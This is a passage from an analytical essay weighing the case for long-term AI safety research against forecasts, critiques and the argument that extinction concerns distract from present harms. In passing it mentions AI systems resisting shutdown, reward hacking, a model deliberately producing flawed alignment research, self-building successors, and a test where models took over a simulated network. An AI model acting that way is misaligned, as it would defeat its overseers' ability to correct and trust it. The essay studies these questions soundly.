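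The comparison with home insurance also obscures what p means. For a homeowner, p is the probability of a fire, which is always bad. In the agenda, p is the probability that AI research succeeds, which could turn out very well. The chance that success leads to disaster is implicit in L, the loss, where $10 trillion might stand for a 10% chance of losing $100 trillion. Someone who thinks very capable AI is almost certain but easy to control can therefore reject the argument without disputing the agenda's evidence.

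The condition also does not show how much to spend. If the first $10 million removes 0.1% of the risk and the next $10 million removes 0.005%, the second $10 million buys only $5 million of benefit. Even research that is worth more than it costs may do less good than spending the same money elsewhere, for instance on reducing harms that AI already causes.

### Rutherford, Woolley and the record of prediction

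Russell and colleagues supported the first premise by citing two famous mistakes. The physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction. Richard Woolley, the Astronomer Royal, called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956, a year before the Soviet Union launched the first satellite.

An obvious objection is that these cases are selective. Experts have also rightly dismissed many inventions that never worked, and AI researchers have made the opposite mistake of expecting progress too soon. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.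 Even Woolley's mistake is less clear than it looks, because probes have reached other planets but people have not.

These failures justify distrusting an early date, but they give little reason to think the technology will never arrive, since the chess computer did arrive, 29 years late. Together, the two kinds of mistake suggest that experts are bad at predicting technology, whether they expect it too soon or not at all. That is enough to support the premise, which requires only a non-negligible probability.

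A few researchers have made the stronger claim that superhuman AI is impossible. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell complained that a report from the One Hundred Year Study had called superhuman robots probably impossible but gave no argument for this. He asked what evidence could show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. This is a fair challenge to the claim that superhuman AI will never exist, but it doesn't help us judge whether it will arrive this century.

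### Etzioni's survey

AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that in March 2016 the AAAI sent 193 of its fellows a single question on Oren Etzioni's behalf, about when "we will achieve Superintelligence" as Nick Bostrom had defined it. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said it would never happen. Etzioni described 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

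Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review. They pointed out that Bostrom had asked researchers about a threat, while Etzioni had not. More than half of the highly cited researchers who answered Bostrom's survey saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" on Etzioni's form, and Bostrom thought the dates in his own surveys were, if anything, too early. Neither Russell's argument nor Bostrom's depended on superintelligence being imminent. Russell and Dafoe added that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

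Dafoe and Russell made the stronger argument in this exchange. Another problem with the survey, which they didn't mention, is that it collected best guesses. A fellow who thought there was a 20% chance of superintelligence by 2041 would still have ticked "more than 25 years", so the answers cannot show that the chance of it arriving sooner was negligible. But Dafoe and Russell's own figure needs care, because it combines people who feared a somewhat worse world with people who feared extinction.

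In his reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting a colleague who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that claims about AI risk should be based on data, and left the remaining questions to be settled over time.

### Forecasts of general AI in 2026

The first premise is much easier to defend after ten more years of evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a standing panel surveyed in April and May 2026. It counts a system as general AI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming such AI arrives by then, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records.

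Half of 80% is 40%, so these answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. Etzioni's 25 years end nine years earlier, in 2041, so the typical expert of 2026 might still have chosen the same answer as most of the fellows Etzioni surveyed, while giving a probability hundreds of times higher than the 0.07% at which the 2015 grants break even.

Other forecasts have moved earlier. According to Nautilus, AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. A study published in October 2025 put that date at 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* (2026) reports the 2025 study's figures and the view of Ng, one of the best-known sceptics. In 2015 Ng spoke of a wait of hundreds of years, perhaps thousands, but in February 2026 he said "many decades".

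None of these numbers is precise. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which reported the panel's first results, found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute also had to correct its account of one early question, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The question asked panellists to predict a later judgement by the panel, and readers had objected that the report presented the answers as ordinary probabilities. The forecast for general AI also depends on what the panel will agree, so it partly measures expectations about other people's opinions.

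The heads of AI companies expect faster progress than most of the panel does. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers regarded such claims as marketing, and noted that the claims help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Some of the apparent disagreement about dates probably comes from differing definitions of artificial general intelligence, which has no agreed meaning (Fortune, 2026). Ng's definition requires a system to be able to learn to drive a lorry, while the Forecasting Research Institute's does not require physical work.

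The insurance argument still holds in light of all this, because it requires p to be above a low threshold, and p could be above it on either Ng's "many decades" or the panel's 2050.

### Forecasts of an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a separate and more contested forecast. In 2015 Dietterich and Horvitz thought it ran counter to what computer scientists knew about the limits computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. They allowed, however, that systems that improved their own design might make significant jumps.

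By 2026 some people in the industry considered an intelligence explosion likely and close. In *Import AI 455*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of AI research with no human involvement at 60% or more by the end of 2028, meaning a system that could plausibly build its own successor. He called this a reluctant view. Clark, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and others also published a joint paper on an intelligence explosion in 2026. Their involvement shows how far the subject has moved since the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009, but doesn't by itself make the event more probable. That summer, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) also moved the AI Futures Model's forecast "slightly shorter". Among other things, the model predicts when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

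Automating research would not guarantee an intelligence explosion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examined the mathematics and found that growth towards a vertical asymptote, where capability would become infinite at a finite date, is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Such growth requires the "generation time", the time an AI system takes to produce its successor, to fall rapidly towards zero.

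Suppose the first successor takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total, 12 + 6 + 3 + … months, never exceeds 24, so an unlimited number of generations would fit into two years. If training and testing can never take less than 3 months, only four generations fit (12 + 6 + 3 + 3). If each were twice as capable as the last, the result would be a dramatic but finite 16-fold improvement. Ord also described growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote, which would happen if each generation took 3 months and the improvement per generation rose from twofold to threefold to fourfold and so on.

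The difference matters for safety because a three-month generation gives people some time to test each system before it builds the next, which they would not have if the generation time were near zero.

### How large the loss would be

The agenda offers almost no defence of the second premise in its opening paragraphs, and several prominent people reject it. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that the safety culture of advanced societies would deal with serious risks from AI. Yann LeCun argued that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless someone builds it in. Russell answered Pinker in 2019 that a safety culture consists of people pointing out possible failures, so it cannot be a reason for them to stop. He replied to LeCun that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. The research on shutdown is based on this reasoning.

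Russell also thought L should include the benefits people would lose after an accident. He noted that in the two decades from 1991, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the annual rate just before the Chernobyl disaster. A serious AI accident could likewise deprive people of much of what they hoped to gain from AI, even if the direct damage was limited.

In AI Impacts' third survey, half of the experts who responded gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports Thomas Dietterich's objection that asking the question this way itself promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. He has a point about the wording, and few respondents can have had much evidence for their number. But their answers would have to be too high by a very large factor for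 L to be small. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* says that even 5%, the lower end of David Dalrymple's range, could make AI the biggest threat humanity faces.

A very large L is a problem for this argument. If the possible loss is the whole human future, almost any p and r will satisfy the condition, so the argument seems to justify any project said to reduce the risk. The case for a project then depends almost entirely on whether r is really above zero.

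### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng's objection is mainly about r. In February 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, he told Splinter that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars (*The case against killer robots*). People might one day live there and suffer terribly from it, he said, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now". *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) reports that he later made the same comparison with Alpha Centauri instead of Mars. He used the Mars comparison again at a conference in March 2016, according to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016).

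One claim in the comparison is that the problem is hundreds of years away, which Ng no longer believes. The other is that nobody can usefully work on it yet, because human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". Shorter forecasts do not refute this second claim.

Russell replied that when to start depends on how long a solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. He thought AI was more like a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there, because companies were already spending heavily on more capable systems. The Mars analogy has become more apt since then. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes start-ups whose stated purpose is to build AI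 that improves itself, one of which has raised hundreds of millions of dollars.

Before Ng spoke, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had already recommended starting early because the work will probably need several decades of research and coordination. Its two writers expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, took Ng's image literally and replied that overpopulation is already a problem on Earth, so solving it here would help on Mars.

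The asteroid analogy is imperfect because astronomers would know the asteroid's path, mass and date of impact. Ng's complaint was that nobody knew what the dangerous AI system would look like.

An example shows what the two sides need to assume. Suppose very capable AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 60 years from now, and making it safe takes 20 years of research.

| When research starts | Years of research needed | Ready in year | Chance that AI arrives first |
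|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20 | 20 | 20% |
| In 10 years | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| In 10 years | 12 | 22 | 24% |
| In 10 years | 8 | 18 | 16% |

If researchers learn nothing by waiting, a ten-year delay doubles the chance that they will be unprepared. But researchers who start later could study systems much closer to the dangerous ones. If that more than halves the time they need, waiting is the better choice. Ng's argument therefore depends on early work being much less productive than late work, while Russell's depends on it being at least half as productive.

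Events since 2015 partly support each side. Developers have made little use of the agenda's theoretical work on self-modifying systems and utility functions, as Ng might have predicted. But within about ten years they needed research on two "long-term" topics, inferring what people want from their behaviour and containing a misbehaving system. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, told Conn in 2016 that he found Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work thought-provoking but that researchers should, for now, stick to systems like those already built. The five problems he and his colleagues chose included reward hacking and supervising a system when human judgement is expensive, both of which are now everyday concerns for AI companies.

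This success may not extend to the systems that most worried Russell and colleagues. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, told Transformer that his field was still working "on easy mode", because models were not yet really superhuman. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* similarly argues that developers have so far met only the easy version of the problem of models learning bad goals or characters in training. Work on current models clearly has some value, but nobody yet knows how much of it will apply to superhuman ones.

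### Casper's case against alignment research

Research meant to reduce a risk can increase it, as in the last row of the first table, where r is negative. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes several ways this could happen with alignment research.

In the "dangerous valley", a system becomes safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else. Suppose a developer would earn $50 million from releasing a system, and a failure would cost the developer $1 billion and the public $100 billion. If the chance of failure is 10%, the developer's expected loss from failure is $100 million, which exceeds its earnings, so it keeps the system in the laboratory. If alignment research cuts the chance to 1%, that expected loss falls to $10 million and the developer releases the system. The public now bears an expected loss of $1 billion. Unless the public gains at least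 that much from using the system, the research has made it worse off.

The "bad principal" problem arises when the person in charge of an AI system wants to do harm. If that person is a dictator, a system that reliably obeys him is more dangerous than one that often fails to do what he wants.

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who is joining Harvard's public policy school, builds a wider case on such concerns in *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge* (2025). He argues that alignment can be enough for safety only if the people who control AI are reliably benevolent and the combined effects of many systems cause no catastrophe. He compares AI with nuclear technology, where power stations and bombs work as their users intend, yet the world is still in danger of nuclear war. Better alignment, he adds, could also make powerful AI arrive sooner and make misuse more harmful.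 He would rather build governments' capacity to oversee AI, make companies more transparent and prepare for disasters.

In the 2025 essay he accepted that alignment solutions would sometimes be useful, but in a June 2026 interview with Liron Shapira he said he would like to "halt the research enterprise" on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He puts the danger at 5% to 10% and supports a pause in AI development. He also does technical work himself, spending about half his effort on safeguards that users cannot easily strip from openly available models. So he accepts the first two premises of the insurance argument but denies the fourth for research on aligning superintelligent systems.

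Readers made two main replies to Casper's essay. One was that alignment is like the strictest laboratory precautions for dangerous viruses: inventing them was worthwhile even though some laboratories ignore them, and other people can work on enforcement. Casper answered that he was glad such precautions existed, but objected to companies giving alignment more attention than its usefulness deserved. The other reply was that very capable AI, if aligned, would help people solve the institutional problems. Casper thought this assumed that existing institutions would lose control, which he considered unlikely.

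The nuclear comparison shows that alignment is not enough, but not that it is harmful, because the world would hardly be safer if reactors and warheads often malfunctioned. The claim that alignment speeds up AI has better support. ChatGPT, which greatly increased commercial interest in language models, depended on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which came out of alignment research. But other companies might have found another route to the same product within a year or two, so the size of the effect is a guess.

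Casper is also too harsh on earlier agendas. He lists Amodei's 2016 paper among those that bear limited resemblance to today's key challenges, although reward hacking was one of its five problems. His case is strongest against work that mainly makes a product more obedient to its owner. It is weaker against research on monitoring or containment, and it gives no reason to start later. Competent regulators take years to train, so an early start may matter as much for his programme as for the one he opposes.

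### Dietterich and Horvitz's order of priorities

Dietterich and Horvitz had occupied a more moderate position in October 2015, when they were the current and a former president of the AAAI. They wanted computer scientists to investigate any way in which people might lose control of machine intelligence, even if the risks were "very small and far in the future". This is essentially the insurance argument. But they went straight on to say that it was more important to work intensively on five risks of systems already in use or close to it:

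- programming errors in AI software
- cyberattacks
- the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, in which a system carries out an instruction too literally, such as a car that drives at 125 miles an hour because its passenger asked to reach the airport as quickly as possible
- confusion when control passes between a person and a machine, which has contributed to airline accidents
- the effects of automation on jobs and the distribution of wealth

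They asked for more money for the first four and for collaboration with economists on the fifth. For the long term, they proposed that researchers first study whether superintelligence or anything else could lead to even a temporary loss of control. If researchers found a significant risk, they should then develop safety practices to neutralise it.

This approach works well when little is known about p and r. Suppose a $1 million study has a 5% chance of identifying a research programme whose benefits exceed its costs by $100 million. The study is worth $5 million on average, even though it will probably find nothing. Dietterich and Horvitz could therefore support such a study while doubting that there was anything to find.

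The weakness is in the step from study to action, which works if a study can detect the danger early enough to develop the safety practices. If experts remain as divided as they were in 2026, nobody will be able to say exactly when the first stage has ended.

They also noted that a system with access to weapons, financial markets or machines that make biological molecules could be dangerous without being particularly intelligent. The agenda's condition leaves out this possibility, so the relevant p may be higher than the probability of AI that surpasses people in most cognitive tasks.

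### If little time is left

The comparison to insurance suits a danger that is improbable or far away. If Clark is right about 2028, the first premise is no longer in doubt and the comparison fails, because insurers don't sell policies against damage that is already happening.

A shorter deadline raises p but can lower r. A ten-year research project started at the end of 2026 will finish in 2036. On Clark's estimate, there is at least a 60% chance that this will be too late to influence the first system able to build its own successor. The project keeps whatever value it has in the remaining cases, so a short forecast is a reason to shift effort towards quicker projects, but not to cancel slow ones. Someone who trusts the Forecasting Research Institute's panel more than Clark's estimate would shift less effort.

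AI might also do some of the research. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, from a talk at Anthropic in April 2025, treats whether people can safely automate alignment research as the key question. If they can, years of work might fit into months, and much of the case for starting early would disappear. But they would be relying on systems whose alignment is in doubt. A model could accidentally or deliberately produce subtly flawed research, and people would have to catch the flaws in a field where experts already disagree about what counts as progress. If people had done some of the work in advance, they would at least have something to check the results against.

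The third premise changes most. If a solution needs five years and AI arrives in two, extra grants can't close the gap. A delay might, but it is no longer a "modest investment". With p at 60% and L still at $10 trillion, a delay that removed 5% of the risk would be worth $300 billion, and it could easily cost that much in lost products and medical advances. Supporters of a pause therefore have to defend particular values of p, L and r, which Russell and colleagues could leave vague in 2015.

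In the summer of 2026, the think tank IFP published 23 ideas for governments facing the automation of AI research, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 468*. IFP called them "low-regret", meaning that policymakers should have little reason to regret adopting them even if the most alarming forecasts prove wrong.

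## The argument that long-term concerns distract from present harms

When Russell and colleagues called long-term research cheap, they were counting money. Critics add another cost. They argue that talk of extreme risk uses up attention that should go to people whom AI already harms, so even a small research programme may be expensive. Their reasoning usually runs like this:

1. Attention, money and talent are limited.
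2. Talk of extreme future risk draws them away from harms that AI causes now.
3. The present harms are certain and fall mainly on people with little power, while the extreme risks are speculative.
4. The emphasis should therefore shift to present harms.

Most of the dispute is about the second premise, a factual claim about cause and effect, but the conclusion also depends on the third. A doctor who leaves a patient with a sprained ankle to treat a heart attack also shifts her attention, but nobody objects, because the heart attack is more urgent.

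### From Crawford's op-ed to the open letters of 2023

Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, published the best-known early version of this argument in the New York Times in June 2016. In *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, she wrote that warnings about superintelligence had attracted millions of dollars, but that "this hand-wringing is a distraction" from the discrimination in existing software. She described the loudest voices as affluent white men, and suggested that they focused on superintelligence because they may have little else to fear from AI. She wrote that the threats had already arrived for people who face bias.

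Four months later, Crawford and Calo (2016) gave examples in *Nature*. One was a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well for most patients but advised doctors to send home people with asthma, who are at high risk. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the program's data as people who had needed further care. Another was a Chicago system for identifying people likely to be involved in a shooting, which made the police more likely to target certain people but did not reduce crime.

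Crawford and Calo wanted funders to invest much more in "social-systems analysis", which studies an AI system's effects on everyone involved, from its conception to its regulation. They objected to hypothetical cases in general, including whom a self-driving car should kill when a crash is unavoidable. They thought debating this case neglected wider questions, such as whether the money would be better spent on public transport. Self-driving cars are a short-term topic in the 2015 agenda, so Crawford and Calo were separating documented effects from imagined ones, which does not match the agenda's division between short-term and long-term research.

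The dispute intensified after the release of ChatGPT. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Nine days later, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They complained that the letter did not address the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media or the concentration of power.

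That complaint was too strong. According to a copy of the *FLI open letter*, the signatories asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda and automate away all jobs, as well as whether people should risk losing control of civilisation. Gebru and her colleagues made a better point, that writing about "powerful digital minds" makes the software look like the culprit, although companies decide what to build and release. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

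Goudarzi (2023) reported that on 30 May more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) objected that the statement again drew attention away from propaganda and bias. In June, Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* described a harm that could occur even if attention were unlimited. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for AI, which attracts investment, weakens the case for regulation and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

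### Three kinds of distraction

Critics often don't distinguish between distracting the public, distracting policymakers and distracting research funders. Each could happen without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

| Who loses sight of present harms | Evidence for the claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The public | People who read about extinction worry less about bias, or news outlets cover bias less | Concern and coverage stay level or rise |
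| Policymakers | Legislators drop or weaken bills on present harms because extreme risk takes up their time | The same legislators pass both kinds of law |
| Research funders | Funders cut work on present harms to pay for long-term research | New money pays for the long-term research |

### The experiments of Hoes and Gilardi

The best evidence on whether long-term concerns distract the public comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

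In each study, one group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read five about immediate risks, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the results.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that the question might mix up an outcome's likelihood with its impact, so in Study 2 they asked separately about likelihood within ten years and about impact. Study 3 included all three measures.

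The table shows how reading about existential threats changed people's ratings. The last column gives the p-value, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses. By convention, a result is statistically significant if this value is below 0.05.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
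| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about extinction made people somewhat more worried about extinction, and mostly left their worries about immediate harm unchanged or slightly higher. The exception was a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Study 3 did not replicate this fall. Its unadjusted p-value was 0.45, which implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points in either direction, so its result is compatible with a fall of about 0.2 points but hardly with one of 0.4. Participants in Study 3 also rated immediate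 harms as more likely than existential ones.

These experiments tested public concern, not budgets or laws, and they tested only one way the public might be distracted. Every participant had to think about immediate harms because the survey asked about them. A newspaper that fills its front page with stories about extinction may leave no room for one about lending software, and its readers may never think about that subject. People can also rate two risks highly at once, but the time they spend campaigning about one is unavailable for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the result counts against a simple distraction of individuals but leaves open what happens to political agendas, expertise and funding.

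### Laws on present and extreme risks

*Big bang, low bar* notes that extreme risk had come up in the White House and Downing Street by the time Britain held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Three of the summit's four round tables on risk covered subjects related to extreme risk, and the fourth was on democracy, rights and fairness.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found little sign that long-term concerns had drawn attention away from present harms. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2015 and 2023 letters.) President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues thought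 the summit's emphasis was natural for an international meeting, since climate summits also give global warming priority over air pollution.

Some legislators also sided with the critics. A House of Lords report called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

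Later events fit the distraction argument better. In 2026 Illinois regulated the most powerful models while Colorado weakened its law on automated decisions. The same year, the European Union postponed its requirements for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models. A critic could reasonably say that lawmakers were prioritizing hypothetical disasters over present harms.

But late technical standards in Europe and lawsuits in Colorado are other possible explanations. Companies that use AI to hire or lend also have reasons to resist these rules, whatever anyone believes about extinction. And the European changes that brought the delay also banned AI-generated intimate images, which are a present harm. Better evidence would come from legislators, such as records showing that a committee had abandoned a bill on bias to make time for one on frontier models.

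### Grants for AI ethics

There is even less evidence that long-term concerns have drawn research money away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues point out that AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding as concern about extinction grew. In 2021, for example, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, raising its annual support from about $114,000 to $443,000. Ford's annual support for DAIR rose from about $333,000 to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies said they would give more than $200 million to work on AI's current harms.

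These grants make a sudden collapse in funding implausible, but they cover only a few organisations and one short period, and some foundations may have settled their plans before the letters of 2023. They also can't show how much the organisations would have received if nobody had been worried about extinction. Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Swoboda and colleagues measured how research budgets were split between the two kinds of work.

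A complete record of how funding is divided would not settle whether long-term concerns distract from present harms. Suppose spending on present harms rises from $20 million to $30 million while spending on extreme risk rises from $5 million to $45 million. The share for present harms falls from 80% to 40%, even though their funding has grown by half. If the extra $40 million for extreme risk came from donors who care only about extinction, work on present harms has lost nothing. If some of it would otherwise have paid for research on bias, there has been a distraction, but the totals are the same in both cases.

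The 2015 grants look more like new money than money taken from work on present harms. Elon Musk said he pledged $10 million because AI researchers supported safety work, so he would probably not have spent it on the problem of biased lending software. Some of the money also paid for short-term work on legal liability and the future of jobs.

### Whether the two concerns compete

Swoboda and colleagues make this reply more generally, arguing that attention and resources are not always fixed and that interest in a very large risk can draw attention to smaller ones. They also doubt that warnings about existential risk caused the boom in AI investment that *Nature* feared. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the warnings.

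However, their reconstruction makes the distraction argument easier to reject than it should be. It requires the warnings to have four effects: more hype and investment, executives who dominate the policy debate, companies that steer discussion towards the future, and legislation aimed at future AI. A critic needs only one of these to be true. Some resources are also harder to increase than money. A doctoral student who spends four years on how to contain a superintelligence can't also spend them on hospital software, and a legislature has a limited number of days for hearings. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, removing bias and toxic material from training data might deserve priority for reducing present harms but do little about extreme ones.

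A more constructive reply is that work on present harms and work on long-term risks can help each other. In his response to Crawford's op-ed, Baum (2016) proposed changing the norms of AI research so that benefit to society mattered more than technical progress for its own sake. He also wanted governments to have more expertise, and technical work to prevent side effects, such as a drone killing civilians when it attacks terrorists or a future share-trading system attacking people. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that addressing current problems could help prevent extinction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* supports this view by treating present harms as able to worsen other existential risks.

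The critics can accept all this and still object to the emphasis, because a shared solution helps with present problems only if someone also applies it to them. Transparency about training data, which Gebru and her colleagues wanted, might well serve both causes. But an auditor who checks whether a frontier developer has followed its plan for catastrophic risks learns nothing about whether a lender's software treats two ethnic groups fairly.

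### Which mistake would cost more

Other defenders of long-term work accept that it may divert some attention but argue that neglecting it would be worse. *Nature and the machines* accuses *Nature* of failing to consider the consequences of being wrong. If the editors dismiss a real danger, the harm could be enormous, whereas unnecessary concern wastes some time and money.

The case for long-term research depends on how much the research reduces the risk, as well as on the size of the stakes. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a $10 trillion loss, as in the earlier example of the insurance argument, and that $10 million spent on present harms reliably prevents $30 million of damage. Spending the same $10 million on long-term research is worth $100 million if it removes 0.1% of the risk, but only $1 million if it removes 0.001%. Someone choosing between the two should therefore prefer long-term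 research only if they are at least 29% confident that it would remove 0.1%. Ten years after the 2015 agenda, reasonable people still differ by more than 29 percentage points in their confidence that early research achieves that much.

A comparison in dollars also leaves out the critics' point about fairness. A refused loan may cost a poor family and a rich family $5,000 each, but only the poor family might lose its home. Someone who gives extra weight to people with little power would need more than 29% confidence, although extinction would kill those people too.

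*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) objects that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. It argues that industry leaders should have shut down their data centres immediately if they believed their existing or next systems might kill everyone. Whether they did so is a fair test of their sincerity but a poor test of the risk. An executive may believe the danger is real and continue because a competitor would otherwise build the same systems first. Work on a later danger is also urgent if the solution takes long enough to develop.

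### The argument in 2026

By 2026 some critics had changed their minds about what people were being distracted from. In Breakthrough Journal, two long-standing sceptics of environmental doom argued that fear of extinction had "diverted time and attention" from the ways in which people might misuse AI. They were less concerned with bias than with catastrophes short of extinction. They noted that a 2025 RAND study had ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, although such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people or more. Considering only extinction would exclude a disaster of that size. This version of the argument does not count against much of the long-term agenda, since several of its topics, such as security, matter for smaller catastrophes too.

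Sceptics were also still making the older version of the argument in November. TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state, reported their concerns that talk of doomsday distracts from more immediate effects and could lead to rules that favour large companies. It also quoted Yann LeCun, who considers centralised control of AI the biggest danger because he expects AI to filter all the information people receive.

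That autumn, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that warnings of extinction were sincere rather than a marketing trick, but wrong and counterproductive for safety. They still agreed with those who gave the warnings that society spends far too little on preventing catastrophes.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example was pandemics. In 2019, a report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. It put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries. That is at most about $15 billion a year worldwide, against a loss of more than $4 trillion. Preparation would pay for itself if it cut the annual chance of such a pandemic by about a third of a percentage point, without counting the value of the lives saved.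 Yet both before and after COVID-19, governments failed to carry out most of the recommendations they received. Narayanan and Kapoor thought cybersecurity was even worse off, because hardly anyone models how attacks could cascade. They said Dario Amodei's warning about swarms of agents "taking over the entire internet" was worth studying.

So Narayanan and Kapoor accept the reasoning behind the insurance argument when the danger has a well-understood cause, but not its extension to superintelligence. In a 2025 essay that shares the newsletter's name, they compared AI to electricity and objected to treating it as "akin to a separate species", as the Berkman Klein Center (2025) reported. According to dkalish in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the central disagreement is over whether a more capable system becomes more powerful almost automatically, as those who fear superintelligence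 expect. Narayanan and Kapoor think a system's power depends on what people and institutions let it do, so most safety work should concern institutions, incentives and regulation. In the newsletter they also described AI as amplifying existing risks, and objected to treating a problem such as AI-assisted biological weapons as one for alignment research.

AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of the 2025 essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it. It also rejects classing some risks as "speculative" and giving them lower priority. AISI's Zero Energy test doesn't settle the dispute, because the simulated network that OpenAI's models took over had no security staff. The test is therefore better evidence of capability than of the power to overcome people who resist.

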